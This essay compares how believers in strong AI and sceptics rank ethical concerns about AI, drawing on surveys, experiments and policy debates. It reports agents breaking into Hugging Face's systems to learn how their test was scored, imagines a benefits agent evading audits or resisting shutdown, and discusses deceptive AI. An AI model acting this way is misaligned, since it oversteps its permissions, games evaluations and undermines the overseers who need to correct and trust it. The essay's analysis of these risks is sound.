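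The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 apparently did so to learn how their hacking test was scored, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This supports the answer to LeCun, because agents with a limited task took a harmful, unauthorised step that seemed useful to them, which can be explained without supposing that they wanted to dominate anyone. LeCun blames badly designed test environments, which explains how the agents could get out but not why they tried. The incident does not show that the agents wanted lasting power, or could have kept it against people trying to take it back. It also does not show that narrow systems would behave this way, because the agents ran on general-purpose models with broad knowledge of the world.

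## How each position orders ethical concerns

After reading about the break-in at Hugging Face, a believer is likely to ask what more capable agents would do in the same position, while a sceptic is more likely to ask who designed the test and who should pay for the damage. One person can ask both questions, but believers and sceptics rank the concerns differently, and each ranking depends on claims about what AI is or will become.

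### What each position puts first

| Position | Concern | Claim behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | Loss of control | Machines can surpass people, and some would pursue goals that conflict with ours |
| Believers | Extinction | People could not recover from losing control, and might not survive it |
| Believers | Moral status of machines | Some machine could be conscious or able to suffer |
| Believers | Abundance | Machines could do nearly all work, and most people would benefit |
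| Sceptics | Bias | Systems in use learn from records of unequal treatment and repeat it |
| Sceptics | Labour | Employers use AI to replace workers or worsen their conditions |
| Sceptics | Surveillance | AI makes it cheap to watch large numbers of people |
| Sceptics | Accountability | Organisations let software decide, and then nobody answers for the decision |
| Sceptics | Concentrated power | A few companies control systems on which everyone else depends |
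| Sceptics | Misplaced trust | People credit software with knowledge or independence that it lacks |

The sceptics' concerns don't depend on any view about general AI. A program that marks down women's job applications harms those women whether or not anyone builds a machine with human-level intelligence, so a believer can accept every claim in the lower part of the table. Sceptics need a further claim only if they rank these concerns above the believers'. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (Hanssen and Nichele, 2019) called worries about AGI "less pressing", partly because nobody knew how to give machines common sense. Hanssen and Nichele feared that debates about AGI would overshadow the regulation of narrow systems already in use. Anyone who ranks concerns by how far off general AI seems has to revise the ranking as the technology changes, and it has changed a great deal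 since 2019.

The moral status of machines is an odd item on the believers' list because it depends on whether a machine could suffer, not on how competent it is. Believers consider it urgent because software is so easy to copy that a mistake about one suffering program could be repeated a billion times.

Labour is a concern for both positions. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* describes hypothetical machines that think at digital speeds, never rest and work with trillions of copies of themselves. Such machines could transform medicine, but the paper also predicts that they will cause mass unemployment, which harms people's health. Abundance therefore depends on who owns the machines as well as on what they can do. Sceptics start with workers AI affects now. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, mention contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for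 OpenAI at low pay.

Schneier and Sanders also describe a group that fits neither list, the "warriors", who worry mainly about terrorists with powerful AI or about the United States falling behind China. Some have real security concerns and others want government contracts.

The ordering also depends on what "AI" means. It can refer to machine learning, to general AI, or to a whole arrangement of software, data, devices and people. Machine learning raises problems such as opacity, since even experts struggle to explain what a trained network does. General AI raises questions about the nature of intelligence and of human beings. Most of the sceptics' concerns are about the whole arrangement. For example, a taxi driver who takes orders from an app has less freedom because of how a company uses the software, and a more accurate algorithm would not change that.

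### An AI agent in a benefits office

Suppose a city puts an AI agent in charge of housing benefit. The agent reads applications, checks bank records, approves or stops payments, and opens fraud investigations. It handles 100,000 cases a year and gets 1% of them wrong, half the error rate of the staff it replaced.

A sceptic would first ask who is in the 1%. If recent immigrants make up a tenth of the claimants but suffer 400 of the 1,000 errors, the agent gets 4% of their cases wrong and about 0.7% of everyone else's. The overall error rate fell, but immigrants may be worse off than before. A tenant who loses her home after a mistaken decision will also want to know who made it. Hanssen and Nichele point out that people make mistakes but are legally accountable for them, and suggest that giving autonomous systems legal responsibility may be more dangerous than software that lacks ethical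 rules.

The other concerns on the sceptics' list soon follow. The city has dismissed most of its caseworkers, and the few who remain must approve 300 decisions a day, so they stop reading them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that organisations may overstate how independent their AI systems are, which obscures the human decisions around them. In this office, people chose how much evidence the agent needs before it stops a payment, and others decided that it could look through bank accounts. The company that supplies the agent may be the only one that can repair it.

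A believer in strong AI would worry even if the city fixed all of this. An agent told to shorten waiting times might find a way around audits that slow it down. In one office, somebody would probably notice and switch it off. If a thousand agencies relied on the same model, the same fault could appear in all of them, and they might no longer employ anyone who could do the work by hand. The believer would also see a benefit, since families could get an answer in minutes instead of months. Whether the agent deserves moral consideration would depend on evidence that it can suffer.

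An agent could meet one side's standard and fail the other's. It could be under control but unjust, if it obediently carries out a discriminatory policy, or it could treat every applicant fairly but resist being switched off. Some precautions help with both problems, including narrow permissions, a full record of what the agent did, officials with the time and authority to reverse its decisions, and enough trained staff to run the office without it.

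### Evidence about the divide

Academic writing about the ethics of AGI is largely about existential risk, according to a discourse analysis (a close reading that sorts passages by theme) of 81 articles and books. The researcher searched an engineering database and a philosophy database for work that combined ethics with AGI, superintelligence or a similar term. Of the 81 works, 38 were only in the engineering database, 39 were only in the philosophy database, and four were in both.

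Writers in both groups agreed that it was important to prevent extinction, meet obligations to future generations and understand consciousness. They disagreed about who should govern AGI. The technical writers tended to want experts to do it, while the philosophical writers preferred democratic control and doubted that anyone could be an expert on a machine that did not exist. The technical writers were also more favourable to ethics based on rules and duties, although the researcher had expected them to judge actions by their consequences.

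This is good evidence about people who write on AGI, but it is little evidence of how they differ from sceptics, because a scholar who thinks AGI is a distraction and writes about biased policing would not appear in the search results. The two groups are also less distinct than they look, because the analysis sorted works by database, not by the author's training. Quotations from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, appear in both groups.

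In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and estimates that about 10% replied. The 111 participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For eight of the statements, the table gives the share of all participants who agreed and the average rating in each group.

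| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
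| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that anyone could switch a bad system off. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. But the clusters overlap. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

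The "tool" cluster also differs from the sceptical position. Its members wanted AGI sooner than other participants did, whereas a sceptic like Gebru questions whether anyone should build it. LeCun would fit the cluster much better because he expects superhuman machines and does not fear them.

Field suggests that many experts doubt the risks because they don't know the research. Of the participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Doubt might also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who find an idea implausible have less reason to read about it. When Field had participants read a short passage, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news story about AI, their views barely changed. He tested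 knowledge of machine learning and AI safety but not of research on bias or surveillance, so the survey can't show whether the worried participants were similarly unfamiliar with that research.

The safety researchers' answers warrant particular caution. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study, and their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

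### Testing a system with no defined purpose

Engineers test a crane by lifting known weights, because they know what it is for and how much it should carry. Gebru and Torres, in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, argue that nobody can do the same for AGI:

1. To test a system properly for safety, engineers need to know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions.
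2. AGI is supposed to do anything, so it has no defined purpose or conditions.
3. Nobody can therefore test it properly for safety.

They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks instead. They trace the goal of building AGI to what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. According to DAIR's account of their paper, eugenicists' racist, ableist and sexist attitudes remain common in the movement to build AGI. If so, that is a reason to watch who designs these systems and whom the systems harm. But the history of a goal does not show whether a machine is safe, and the argument about testing is just as strong without that history.

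Many believers could add that argument to their own case. If nobody can test AGI for safety, building it is dangerous, as people who fear extinction already argue. Believers who want to build AGI and think they can make it safe would disagree. They can reply that evaluators can test for particular dangers without listing everything a machine might do, as companies do when they measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Similarly, hospitals let new doctors treat patients, under close supervision at first, without testing them on every illness.

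The comparison with doctors is limited because medical schools have long experience of how people fail, and a tired doctor's mistakes are fairly predictable. A test for known dangers can also miss unforeseen ones. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that a general system can't have the kind of safety certificate a crane has, but evaluators can still learn a good deal about it.

A city can also give a general model a narrow job. The agent in the benefits office may run on an LLM that can write poetry and plan holidays, but the city can define which records it may open and what counts as a correct decision. Hanssen and Nichele favour regulating AI at the level of the job. They compare AI to a set of building blocks, and point out that governments regulate lawyers, not the word processors lawyers use. The comparison fits a model that only drafts letters, but is less convincing for an agent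 that can also send them by itself, which a word processor can't do.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their April 2025 Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for putting present and systemic harms first. They accept that AI may transform society, but they expect the change to be gradual, as it was with earlier technologies, and expect people to stay in control of important decisions. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

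"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more observation now would not reveal what governments will do.

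Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the paperclip maximiser scenario because organisations do not hand important decisions to untested machines. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. A more cunning machine might behave well until it had enough power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI can also help to detect it.

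"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks come from people and companies using it for their own ends. These include entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. The paper doesn't predict that these risks will destroy humanity.

The two kinds of risk can call for opposite policies. Someone who fears superintelligence may want only a few closely watched companies to have the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this policy nonproliferation and reject it because it would concentrate power and leave many services dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against phishing, for example, they would rely on email filters and secure browsers, because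 a model has no information about whether the persuasive message it is asked to write will be used for advertising or fraud.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the inference, though it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right. Believers can also question the comparison with YR4. Astronomers could keep watching the asteroid from a safe distance, but people might not find out whether a superintelligence is dangerous until it causes a disaster.

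The Hugging Face incident is a problem for the claim that organisations will catch bad behaviour before they trust a system with anything important, because careful deployment can't prevent harm that happens during testing. But the incident supports the case for resilience, since better isolation and stronger defences at other companies would have helped regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

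### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many sceptics think warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from present problems. One participant interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* granted that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but said this did not mean superintelligence was the greatest risk. Schneier and Sanders likewise warn against letting such scenarios "strategically distract from more immediate concerns", though they think society can deal with more than one problem at a time.

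*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, a critic has to show that hype and investment rose, that talk of existential risk caused the rise, and that the rise made people neglect present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the rise, which is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. It also points out that companies worry about immediate harms because these can damage their brands.

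Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not tone.

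The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the February study they slightly increased it. Across all groups in the June study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

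In the May study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger June study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Reading a few headlines about existential risk probably does not make people care less about present harms, or does so only slightly.

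The experiments cannot rule out distraction over months of news coverage, because participants answered after a single exposure. Participants could also rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time, and any it spends on extinction is unavailable for bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

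Testing this stronger version would mean tracking budgets and agendas over time and comparing what institutions did before and after they took up existential risk. The EU's AI Act addresses both kinds of harm, with rules for high-risk uses and for systemic risk. One law is limited evidence, but it shows that lawmakers can address one kind of harm without excluding the other.

### The cost of being wrong

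If sceptics are wrong about general AI, humanity could suffer an irreversible loss. *Big bang, low bar* makes this point against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million deaths on average.

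Nobody knows whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand. Researchers call a person's estimate of this probability "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates of 0% from LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard way to calculate the number, so each estimate is a personal judgement. Multiplying these estimates by the world's population gives an expected death toll anywhere from zero to nearly everyone, a range too wide to give governments much guidance.

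Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations for another reason. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. A policy's effects are also uncertain, and it may even increase the risk it is meant to reduce. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might prevent a catastrophe, or it might create a single point of failure that causes one.

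If believers are wrong, a government may have limited people's freedom, strengthened a few large companies and delayed useful medicines to prevent something that was never going to happen. It may also have neglected people whom existing systems were harming. Society can recover from these losses, but some are also permanent for the people affected, such as a wrongly evicted family that cannot get back the years it lost.

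The possibility of extinction is a strong reason to fund research and take inexpensive precautions. It is a weaker reason for drastic measures, because they can do serious harm and may not reduce the risk.

### Joining the two agendas

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing people into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the two sets of concerns are connected. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher later proposed separating judgements about particular risks from the politics of risk. A person can then agree that a danger is real while objecting to how a company uses it in lobbying.

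*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage, even if they could not cause one by themselves. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis goes further and holds that the harms themselves could add up to a collapse. The 2022 paper does not estimate the size of the effect it describes, and calls for others to do so.

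Valuing work on present harms for what those harms might lead to carries a risk. Biased decisions in a benefits office deserve attention even if they have no effect on humanity's survival. A joint agenda that funded work on bias only to prevent extinction would still rank ethical concerns as the believers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose "no regret" policies that both sides could support without reordering their concerns. These policies should help whether AI turns out to be normal technology or something far more dangerous. They include transparency rules for developers, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. The two sides would still disagree about open models, which spread power more widely but are impossible to recall.

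In 2026, calls to slow AI development brought part of this agenda into the industry mainstream. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two days later the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. The committee and the companies had different reasons, but both wanted more outside scrutiny of AI.

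Believers and sceptics agree less about the pace of AI development. A believer may welcome an agreement between leading companies to slow down, while a sceptic may see competitors dividing up a market. Schneier and Sanders warned in 2023 that costly rules favoured by AI companies could protect those companies from smaller rivals. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Outside evaluators could serve both agendas if they were asked to check AI systems for discriminatory decisions as well as attempts to escape a test, and were allowed to publish their findings.
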